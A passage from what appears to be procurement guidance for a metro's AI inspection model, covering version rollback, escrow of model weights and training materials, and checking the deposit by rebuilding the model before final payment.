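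If the new version performs poorly, the metro needs to return to the old one. The old weights may not run on the patched driver, so the metro should store the complete software environment and rehearse the switch. An intruder could also use the rollback function to reinstall a version with a known weakness. The metro can reduce that risk by limiting rollback to named versions and requiring two people to approve it. Rollback does not help with drift, because the older model is likely to fit the changed tunnel even worse.

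### What goes into escrow

In escrow, a third party holds material and releases it to the buyer under agreed conditions, such as the supplier's insolvency. The Department for Transport asks for escrow arrangements in its section on obsolescence and defines the contents as "source code or build artefacts". Model weights might count as a build artefact, but training data probably wouldn't.

If the metro has only the weights, it can keep running the model and perhaps adapt it. To rebuild it, another firm would also need the labelled pictures, the training code and settings, the random seeds, the software versions and any earlier model the supplier started from. The supplier may not have the right to deposit pictures or models it licensed from others, so the tender should ask bidders to list what they can't deposit.

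The deposit can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Before the final payment, an assessor should rebuild the model from it once and run the acceptance recordings on the result. The rebuilt file will rarely be identical on different hardware, but its miss rate should be close to the original's. The supplier has to renew the deposit with each release, and the contract must give the metro the right to modify the model and hire someone else to do so. The escrow agent also becomes a target for anyone who wants the weights, so the metro should require the agent to protect the file as strictly as the metro's own analysis zone does.
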